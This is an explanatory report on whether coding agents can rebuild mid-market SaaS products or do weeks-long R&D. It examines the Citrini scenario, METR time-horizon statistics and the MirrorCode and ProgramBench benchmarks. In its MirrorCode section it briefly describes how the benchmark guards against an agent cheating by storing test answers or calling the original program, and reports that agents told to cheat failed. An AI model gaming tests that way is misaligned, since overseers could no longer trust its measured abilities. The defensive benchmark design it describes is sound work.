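# Can AI agents rebuild mid-market software products and do weeks-long research and development? The evidence

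## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal, the window where a programmer types commands, to write code, run it, read any error messages, correct the code and try again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the two that come up most in this debate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then pasted snippets from chatbots into their editors, and from 2025 agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes a whole file at a time.

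Two claims about AI agents spread widely in 2026. One is that a developer using them can rebuild the core functions of a mid-sized company's subscription software in weeks. The other is that agents can do research and development that would take a person many weeks. Both are vaguer than they sound, and people who repeat them tend to drop the qualifiers.

Subscription software of this kind is usually called SaaS, short for software as a service. Customers rent it and use it over the internet, mostly paying per user. Everyday examples include a sales team's contact database, a help desk's ticket queue and a project tracker. The vendor runs the servers and fixes faults. Customers pay every year and can reconsider at each renewal whether the software is worth its price.

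A mid-market product sits between a single-purpose tool and a large enterprise system in size and price. The category is loose, and the companies named in retellings of the claim range from Asana, which makes a project tracker, to ServiceNow, whose software handles internal services for very large firms. Rebuilding one company's product would tell us little about whether agents could rebuild the other's. Core functionality means the main things users do with a product. In a project tracker, these would be creating tasks, assigning them, moving them across a board and commenting on them. It excludes rare cases, connections to other software, customer support and compliance with security and privacy rules.

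### Where the product claim comes from

The product claim comes from a piece of fiction. On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by its chief executive James van Geelen and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment stands at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has dropped 38% from its peak. In the story, companies replaced office workers with AI agents, the workers stopped spending, and the loans and mortgages that depended on their salaries went bad. OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces the preface, where the authors call the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

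The chain starts with software. Coding agents improve abruptly in late 2025, and a competent developer using Claude Code or Codex can now reproduce the core functionality of a mid-market SaaS product in weeks. The copy doesn't handle every unusual case, but it is good enough that a chief information officer with a $500,000 annual contract considers building a replacement in-house. gu-log's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a blog retelling, follows this sequence closely. Feng (2026), in a translator's adaptation of the same title, cautions that not every in-house build succeeds, although vendors lose pricing power immediately.

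This claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. It involves a competent developer copying only the core functions. Success means that an executive asks a question, which is far short of cancelling the contract.

On the other hand, the disclaimer about prediction covers less than it seems to. The memo looks back from 2028, but the jump in coding agents belongs to late 2025, a few months before publication. The later steps are speculation about the future. This one is a statement about tools that readers could already install in February 2026, and anyone with a few free weeks could have tried it. (Feng's version blurs the point by putting it as a condition: "once" developers can do this, executives start asking.)

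It comes with very little evidence and is supported instead by scenes from the imagined future. By mid-2026, procurement staff have watched an internal team build a working prototype that could replace a six-figure contract. A procurement manager at a Fortune 500 company tells a vendor that OpenAI's engineers might replace it, and gets a 30% discount. ServiceNow's growth in new contract value slows from 23% to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, and the company lays off 15% of its staff. None of this had happened when van Geelen and Shah wrote it, which some readers seem to have forgotten. The gu-log post says that data back every step. In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an otherwise critical reply in a financial technology newsletter, Linas cites the imagined discount as evidence that the change in bargaining power is "already real".

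Shah also has a commercial interest. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* notes that he is chief executive of Littlebird, which makes an AI assistant, and that critics might accuse him of promoting his own investments. This interest does not make the claim false, but it is another reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

The claim became broader as it was retold. Linas shortens it to "a competent developer can replicate a mid-market SaaS product in weeks", which extends it from the core functions to the whole product. *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, an article in the business school INSEAD's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, describes a much stronger version, in which anyone who can type a prompt can produce a custom enterprise resource planning system (the software that runs a large company's accounts, stock and orders) in an afternoon.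 The article reasonably calls this thesis naive, but that doesn't refute the weaker claim about what a competent developer can do in weeks.

### Why the fall in share prices does not test it

The essay reached 16 million readers on the social network X, by Linas's count, and markets fell. Linas reports that the Dow Jones index dropped 821 points, the food delivery company DoorDash 6.6%, IBM nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

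It is unclear how much of the fall in software companies' value the essay caused. INSEAD Knowledge blames it for wiping nearly $1 trillion off SaaS firms within days, but at least part of the slide came before the essay was published. *Is AI the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026), an article from the trade magazine CIO.com, describes falls of about 10% at several prominent SaaS companies heading into February, worth $300 billion. It names Anthropic's release of Claude Cowork, an AI product with plugins for legal, marketing and other office work, as one trigger.

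Even if the essay clearly moved share prices, that would not show what coding agents can do. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and the essay gave them no new measurement of what a developer can build. Vendors' profits could fall even if the claim is false, because a buyer who merely threatens to build a replacement may get a discount. Linas makes this point when he writes that even "vaporware", software that does not exist, can push a vendor's prices down if the buyer believes in it. Profits could also hold up if the claim is true, because customers who can copy the software may prefer not to run it themselves.

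The professional rebuttals did not test the claim either. The best known came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, that the firm said the essay showed ignorance of macroeconomics. According to Linas's summary of the firm's data, surveys showed no sudden upturn in how intensely Americans use AI at work, job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and people were founding new businesses at a rapid pace. These are good reasons to doubt a crash by 2028, but they are little evidence about whether one developer can copy a help desk system in a month. Demand for engineers could even be rising because agents make each engineer more productive and so more worth hiring.

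The software step drew less resistance than almost anything else in the essay. In *The Convergence Problem*, the software-systems writer Daly surveys responses to the essay and finds that the Citadel authors and the economist Noah Smith dismissed the wider scenario but conceded that parts of the software business are exposed. Their concession is an informed opinion about an industry, not a report that somebody built something.

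### Who makes the research claim

The second claim is harder to trace to an author. Several writers make similar claims, but they differ on whether they are describing the present or the future and on what counts as research and development.

Anthropic presents the claim as a forecast. It says that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. If the trend holds, Anthropic writes, AI systems in 2027 "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". METR, a research organisation that measures what agents can do on their own, is more explicit about research. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that if recent trends continue, in under a decade agents may match human researchers on challenging projects that take several months.

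The most direct claim about what agents can already do comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026. His claim is limited to software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and inexpensive to check. He expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years or decades. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a third-party summary of the post, puts what his agents achieved in two large software replications at an estimated 3 to 12 months of human work. Even the low end is well past "many weeks". *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member's post from early 2026, also says that agents completed, imperfectly, some well-specified software tasks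 worth many weeks or months of human work.

On research itself Greenblatt has been much more cautious. In an earlier post, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected that by early 2027 AI systems would succeed more often than not on tasks that take an AI company's research engineer one full working day. He has since become more bullish. But the April post still gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI research and development will be fully automatic by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. (Full automation is of course a far higher bar than completing one long project.)

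So the claims about what agents can already do are about software, while most of the claims about research are forecasts. The phrase "research and development" makes this easy to miss, because much of development is ordinary software engineering. Someone who sees an agent do months of programming can truthfully report that it did months of R&D, and a listener can come away believing that it made a discovery.

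### What would count as evidence

Citrini's claim is about a developer who steers agents, while the research claim is usually about an agent working alone. The first would be supported by a build diary that records who the developer was, how many hours they worked and what they had to correct. The second would be supported by the log of a run in which nobody stepped in after the first instruction. Benchmarks usually test the agent alone, which is harder. An agent that passes by itself on a product of realistic size would therefore support Citrini's claim too, but a failure would not disprove the claim, because a developer might have quickly caught the fatal mistake.

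The claim can also refer either to a copy of a product's core functions or to a product that a company can run on. For core functions, good evidence would be held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works, or a group of ordinary users who complete their usual tasks on the copy as well as on the original. A demonstration video is much weaker evidence, because whoever records it chooses what to click. For a product that a company can run on, the evidence has to include months of operation with real data, through updates and attempted break-ins, and eventually a customer cancelling its subscription to the original. The objections from Linas, Daly and INSEAD Knowledge about liability, security and maintenance nearly all concern this second, larger claim. INSEAD Knowledge gives no data for its statement that writing code is 10% of the job and maintaining it the other 90%, though it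 may be a sensible rule of thumb.

The word "weeks" causes the most confusion because it means different things in the two claims. In the product claim it is the time the rebuild takes, so a smaller number is more impressive, while in the research claim it is the time a skilled person would need without AI, so a larger number is more impressive. Both differ from running time, which is how long the agent works. An agent may finish three weeks of human work in an afternoon, or run for three weeks on something a good engineer would have done in a few days. Start and end dates and the developer's hours are enough to check the product claim. The research claim needs a figure for the human time, preferably from skilled people who did the same task and otherwise from an estimate, which is weaker evidence.

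The claim that agents "can" do this work also needs numbers behind it. One success proves that the work is possible, but a company about to drop a vendor or hand over a project would want to know how many other attempts failed and what each one cost.

The last distinction is between software and research. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that in 2026, models such as Anthropic's Fable seem to struggle to do novel research from start to finish, yet the best of them can replicate programs that took years to write, or move Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, into another programming language in a week. The usual explanation is that developers train models by rewarding them on tasks where a computer can check the output, so models improve fastest on those tasks. In the discussion of Greenblatt's Alignment Forum post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*,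 one reader argues that large software copies are also easy to split among many workers who each know little about the whole. The reader thinks this matters more than training for the very longest tasks.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If agents succeed because of their training, they should do well on any long research task with a clear score. If they succeed because the work can be split up, they should struggle with tasks that can't be split, even scored ones. A long project with a reliable score and no obvious way to divide it would help to tell the explanations apart. Evidence for the full research claim would have to come from a project whose answer nobody knew beforehand, where the agent itself had to decide what to try and other researchers could then confirm what it found.

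## What does it mean for a task to be "weeks long"?

The weeks in the research claim refer to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR turns human time into a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, which began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds (one is to identify which of four files is a shell script), and the longest takes about 30 hours.

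Professionals with about five years of experience on average then attempted most of the tasks while being timed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which reduces the effect of a single slow worker. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a computer scored every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score instead of a right answer, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the level people reached.

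The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results, with the success rate on the vertical axis and the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, going from one hour to two covers the same distance as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

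Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time of the task. The fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 12-hour figure that Anthropic quotes is for Claude Opus 4.6. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts h for this model at 11 hours 59 minutes, and other figures in the note imply a β of about 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of 12 hours, or a little over 70 minutes. Both horizons describe the same agent on the same tasks, but people usually quote the 12-hour one.

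### What the latest estimates are worth

In early 2025 Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about 4.9 hours, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to METR data reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its horizon as 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end of that range is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, while the high end is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

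The range is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that even the enlarged suite of early 2026 had nothing over 30 hours, which is less than a working week of about 40. In May, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with the warning "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Any horizon of weeks read off that chart was therefore an extrapolation.

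When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model does very well. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon to nine hours, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks.

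*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the ranges are too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and the much later Sonnet 3.5. This seems right for any two neighbouring models, though it matters less for a trend over several years.

METR has since built a new suite that includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published the update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main result: recent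 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no error range, but it is probably wide, given the history above.

One week is the low end of "weeks". But at that pace, within about eight months the horizon would pass 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. In 2025, when the doubling time was about seven months, they extrapolated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

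The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis of the earlier suite with several different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same.

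These figures all come from METR's mix of tasks, which is mostly software. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. It also estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Why a 50% horizon is not reliability

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. How often will it succeed at a task ten times as long, which is 120 hours or three working weeks?

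The simplest model is a constant failure rate, in which every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. Under this model, if an agent has a 50% chance of completing 12 hours of work, its chance of completing 120 hours is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

METR's logistic curve gives a very different answer. With β at 0.6, making the task ten times as long multiplies the odds against success by 10^0.6, or about four, so a 50% chance of success falls to 20%.

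METR also tried a third curve, the Weibull curve from survival statistics, in which the risk of failure per hour can fall as a task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a shape parameter of about 0.5, where 1 means a constant risk. In the table, all three curves have the same 12-hour horizon.

| Human time of the task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Logistic curve |
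|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 93% | 80% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 28% | 33% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 11% | 20% |

The constant-rate model underestimates how often agents succeed at long tasks, mainly because it treats all tasks of a given length as equally hard. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, an agent with a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks could be one that always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the other half. That agent might well keep succeeding on much longer tasks of the kind it is good at. The model also treats the first serious mistake as the end of the task, but agents can notice and repair mistakes.

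The constant rate also overestimates success on short tasks. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth as long, and for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth.

The 20% figure is still unreliable. A 120-hour task is four times as long as the longest task in the suite used to fit the curve, and two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by nearly a factor of two at that length.

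For a company handing over work, the GPT-5 result may matter more than any of the curves. Rerunning the agent helps with tasks it sometimes passes, provided someone can tell a good result from a bad one, but not with tasks it always fails. If GPT-6 Astra's one-week figure is a 50% horizon and its 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter, as with earlier models, then the tasks it can complete 80% of the time take a person roughly half a day to a day.

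### What long tests add to short ones

If longer tasks simply offer more chances to go wrong, we may learn little from long benchmarks that we couldn't learn from short ones. An agent that passes each stage of a project 95% of the time will finish a 40-stage project about 13% of the time, while one that passes each stage 99% of the time will finish about 67% of the time. The small difference in reliability at each stage is enough to produce this gap, even if the long project is no different in kind from a short one.

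Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose a way to find out whether length does any further damage. The evaluator first divides a long task into stages, each with its own pass condition. The agent then attempts every stage separately, starting from a clean checkpoint at which the earlier stages are already complete. Multiplying its success rates gives an expected rate for the whole task. Finally the same agent, with the same tools, attempts the whole task from start to finish, and the evaluator compares the two rates:

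horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

In their example, a job requires four repairs, and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts that repair alone. The expected rate of completing all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, its success rate is about a quarter of what was expected, and the residual is 1.41. A residual near zero would mean the longer job was harder only because it had more chances to fail. A negative residual would mean the agent did better on the long run than its short runs predict, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes or learned from feedback.

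Peng and colleagues ran no experiments, so they report no residual for any real agent, and they found no published study that carries out the whole procedure. They do collect results that suggest length itself hurts performance. The clearest comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Compounding can't explain that drop, because these figures are averages per bug, not the chances of completing a whole chain. Agents seem to leave behind code that makes later bugs harder for them to fix. In one setting, nearly half of the failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

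SWE-Milestone, which follows the development of seven code repositories, shows an even larger gap. Agents scored roughly 80% or more on milestones attempted separately, but at most 38% when they worked through the milestones on one continuously changing codebase. Nobody has combined the separate scores to predict the continuous result, so it is unclear how much of this gap is ordinary compounding.

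The proposal has limits, most of which Peng and colleagues admit. There is no single correct way to divide a project into stages, and two reasonable divisions could give residuals with opposite signs. A clean checkpoint can give away part of the answer, for example by showing the agent where the problem lies. The separate stages may also get a larger total budget than one long run. If the expected success rate is close to zero, the evaluator learns almost nothing from an agent that fails every time. This is a particular problem for weeks-long projects because they have many stages. Even a large, reliable residual would show only that something goes wrong over a long run. Finding the cause takes further experiments, such as clearing the agent's history halfway through.

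Peng and colleagues also distinguish the amount of work in a task from the depth of its dependencies, which human time alone doesn't do. Renaming a hundred things in a codebase is a lot of work, but no rename depends on another. Changing a database's structure, then the storage code, then the interface, then the app that uses it takes fewer steps, but each depends on the one before.

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they combine many short, independent ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A large software copy probably falls between that kind of task and a single long one, since many of its features can be built in parallel. A reader made this point in the discussion of Greenblatt's post, and it would help explain how agents with a measured horizon of hours could complete software replications that people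 estimate at months of work.

### How people set a human time when nobody has done the task

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Three timings of a three-week task take nine weeks of paid, skilled work, and more if anybody fails. In the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter says that METR's existing set, still incomplete, took several researcher-years. So the longer a task is, the more likely its human time is an estimate. When METR has no successful timing, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. Kwa and colleagues used such estimates for 21 of their tasks.

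METR has checked estimates of task length against the time people later took to complete the tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. At that accuracy, a task estimated at three working weeks would have about an 80% chance of taking between four working days and 12 weeks. A single timed attempt is not much better, at a factor of about three. METR could only check tasks that somebody had finished, all of which took 30 hours or less. No comparable check exists for tasks that take weeks, and the errors there could easily be larger.

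Some of the errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because when estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

Kwa and colleagues' method also ignores how long people spent on failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at their longer tasks succeeded. When half of the professionals who try a task give up, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The two corrections may roughly cancel, but nobody has shown that they do. ErnestScribbler also found that every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically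 fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ.

A task's length also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own coding issues to both contractors and the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Three weeks of work for a newcomer could therefore take someone who knows the project three days or less. For rebuilding another company's product, the newcomer is a fair comparison, because the developer starts without the original code. For research inside a laboratory, the relevant comparison is usually a staff member who has worked on the problem for months.

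This may explain part of the gap that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found between METR-style extrapolations and the companies' own data. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which probably also explains a large part of it, since Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

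Even if measured accurately, the time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

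The benchmarks that come closest to testing the two claims depend on estimates of this kind. SWE-Marathon, a set of large software projects, comes with estimates of 40 to 400 hours. MirrorCode, which asks agents to rebuild existing programs, estimates that one rebuild would take 2 to 17 weeks. That range allows for an error of only about a factor of three in either direction, whereas a fifth of METR's estimates for much shorter tasks were off by more than a factor of four.

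## Can agents rebuild a whole program by watching how it behaves?

Agents can rebuild some whole programs by watching how they behave, including a few that would probably take a person weeks. The best evidence is MirrorCode, the benchmark behind the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed it with METR, which also funded the work. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the first results on METR's site in April as "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". The full benchmark followed in June.

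Results were much worse on a very similar benchmark, ProgramBench, which researchers at Meta published in May 2026. None of the nine models they tested fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode but 0% of ProgramBench, so the gap must come largely from how the two tests work.

### How a MirrorCode task works

All 25 of MirrorCode's target programs have a command-line interface, where the user types a command with some options and the program prints text. They range from small utilities such as cal, which prints a calendar, to interpreters for programming languages. Others handle compression, cryptography or biological data.

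The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can run this reference program on any input, any number of times. If the documentation doesn't explain how cal lays out a leap year, for example, the agent can request February 2024 and look at the result. It has to write its own version without the original source code, the internet or any third-party libraries. Epoch AI points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, because it has no code to translate piece by piece.

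The scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its memory, is simple. It provides a terminal, a file editor and a command that runs the agent's code against the visible tests and returns the score. When the record of the work grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses the earlier part so the run can continue.

Each program comes with hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch took them from the original developers' test suites and real-world data, or wrote them with help from language models. The copy has to print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, so one extra space fails a test. A task counts as solved only if the copy passes every test.

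If the agent could see all the tests, it could store the right answers in a table instead of writing a working program. Epoch therefore hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent. It also grades the copy on a separate machine without the original, so a copy that runs the original would fail. When Epoch told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current scaffold.

### The gotree rebuild

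MirrorCode's best-known result is the rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for phylogenetic trees, which are diagrams of how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing dates. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, though Epoch reasonably calls the copies near-perfect.

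More than one model has rebuilt gotree, so the result wasn't a lucky run. Preliminary results quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) show that Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt it by April. The later MirrorCode paper, quoted in Clark's AI research newsletter *Import AI 466* (2026), reports that Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both rebuilt it in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time.

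The estimate of how long a person would take is the least reliable figure here. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, said in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast that predates the full release, that the benchmark's time estimates are guesses not based on any data. He guessed that another program of about 16,000 lines would take several weeks, but called this "extremely speculative".

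At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours. If a person would need that long, the agent worked 6 to 49 times as fast, at a cost of $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work. If even the low estimate is four times too long and a good engineer would need only 20 hours, the task would no longer be weeks long, but $251 would still be a low price for that much skilled programming.

Gotree may also be one of those large copies that split easily into small jobs. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode's programs as essentially collections of standard functions. This is plausible for gotree, which averages about 400 lines per command. It seems less plausible for Pkl, Apple's configuration language of about 61,000 lines of code, because the parts of a programming language that read the code, compute values and report errors all have to agree with each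 other. Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl too, according to the passage of the paper that Clark quotes.

### What agents have and haven't solved

Opus 4.7 scored highest in the June paper, at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs. When agents failed, their copies still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

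Across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. These counts make the agents look better than the solve rates do because they take the best of many attempts. The 56% solve rate is more relevant to a user who can make only one attempt.

On the remaining four programs, no agent reached 99%. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also struggled with a mathematics package called giac_subset and with mailauth, which handles email authentication. All three have to apply a great many detailed rules correctly, which may be why they are hard. Lines of code are a poor guide to difficulty. Clark gives 87,000 lines for qsv_select, far more than for Pkl, although all it does is select and reorder the columns of a table. (The figure presumably covers the whole toolkit that this command belongs to.)

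Accounts differ on whether any model has rebuilt the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in MirrorCode's "large" group, while the MirrorCode paper counts Pkl as a success. Both could be right if Pkl belongs to the medium group, or if the copy of Pkl, like that of gotree, was near-perfect but failed a few tests.

In MirrorCode's most widely reported run, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch's announcements don't include the program's name or the result. If The Decoder is right about the large group, the run ended without a perfect score. The run is good evidence that an agent can keep working for almost three weeks, but no evidence that it can finish a project of that size.

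Epoch also runs a leaderboard for new models, but its scores aren't comparable with the paper's. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. Agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, which makes 30 tasks. They get three attempts at each task, and each attempt can use up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

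In the paper, agents attempted all 25 programs and had to write the small and medium ones in six languages. The budget was 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on large programs, and there was no time limit. The leaderboard leaves out the easy programs, so the same model could easily score lower there than in the paper. The 19-day run would have exceeded the leaderboard's time limit.

### Why the same model solved nothing on ProgramBench

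*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) takes its 200 programs from open-source projects. The smallest has 212 lines of code. The largest include the database SQLite, the interpreter for the web programming language PHP, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. As in MirrorCode, the agent gets documentation and a program it can run but not read, and has no internet access. It can write its copy in any language.

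Opus 4.7 came closest to solving a task, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the programs (3%).

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 paper | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds on average | None |
| Limit on one attempt | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Needed to solve a task | Every test passed | Every test passed |
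| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Program size can't explain why agents solved none of the ProgramBench programs. The median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and agents also failed to solve much smaller ones. Size probably does matter for FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, on which every model did badly.

The inference budget, meaning how much an agent may spend on one attempt, looks more important. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program, and gotree cost 66 times as much. Yang, Lieret and colleagues argue that their limits did not hold the agents back, because in 98.1% of runs the agent submitted its work voluntarily. But an agent that stops early might have been able to do more. GPT 5.4 submitted after an average of 16 model calls, and in many runs it never changed a file after writing it.

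MirrorCode's results suggest that larger token budgets can help. In April, agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they reached their token limits, and Epoch thought Opus 4.6 would plausibly solve Pkl with a higher budget. Opus 4.7 later solved Pkl, which fits that prediction, but the newer model may simply be better. Adamczewski's best guess was that with enough tokens, agents could rebuild every program in the benchmark up to roughly 100,000 lines, though he was very unsure.

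These budgets are still small compared with salaries. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, an online summary of the April results, puts the cost of a billion-token run at about $550. At that price, an attempt that used the leaderboard's full limit of 10 billion tokens would cost about $5,500.

However, spending more does not guarantee a better result. On ProgramBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per program, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, and reached the 95% mark on about half as many programs. An agent also needs a way to find out what is still wrong with its copy.

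Visible tests help because a MirrorCode agent can run them after every change, and each failed test gives it something specific to fix. When all of them pass, it has a good reason to stop. Adamczewski thinks agents can keep going for so long because the task is specified precisely enough for them to track their progress.

A ProgramBench agent could in principle learn the same things from the reference program, but it has to think of the right inputs itself. That makes a perfect score very hard to reach. The median program has 770 tests. If a copy had a 99% chance of passing each one, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them about once in 2,300 attempts. Real tests overlap, so the true odds are better. But the agent still has to find the last few errors, and the MirrorCode agent gets far more help with that.

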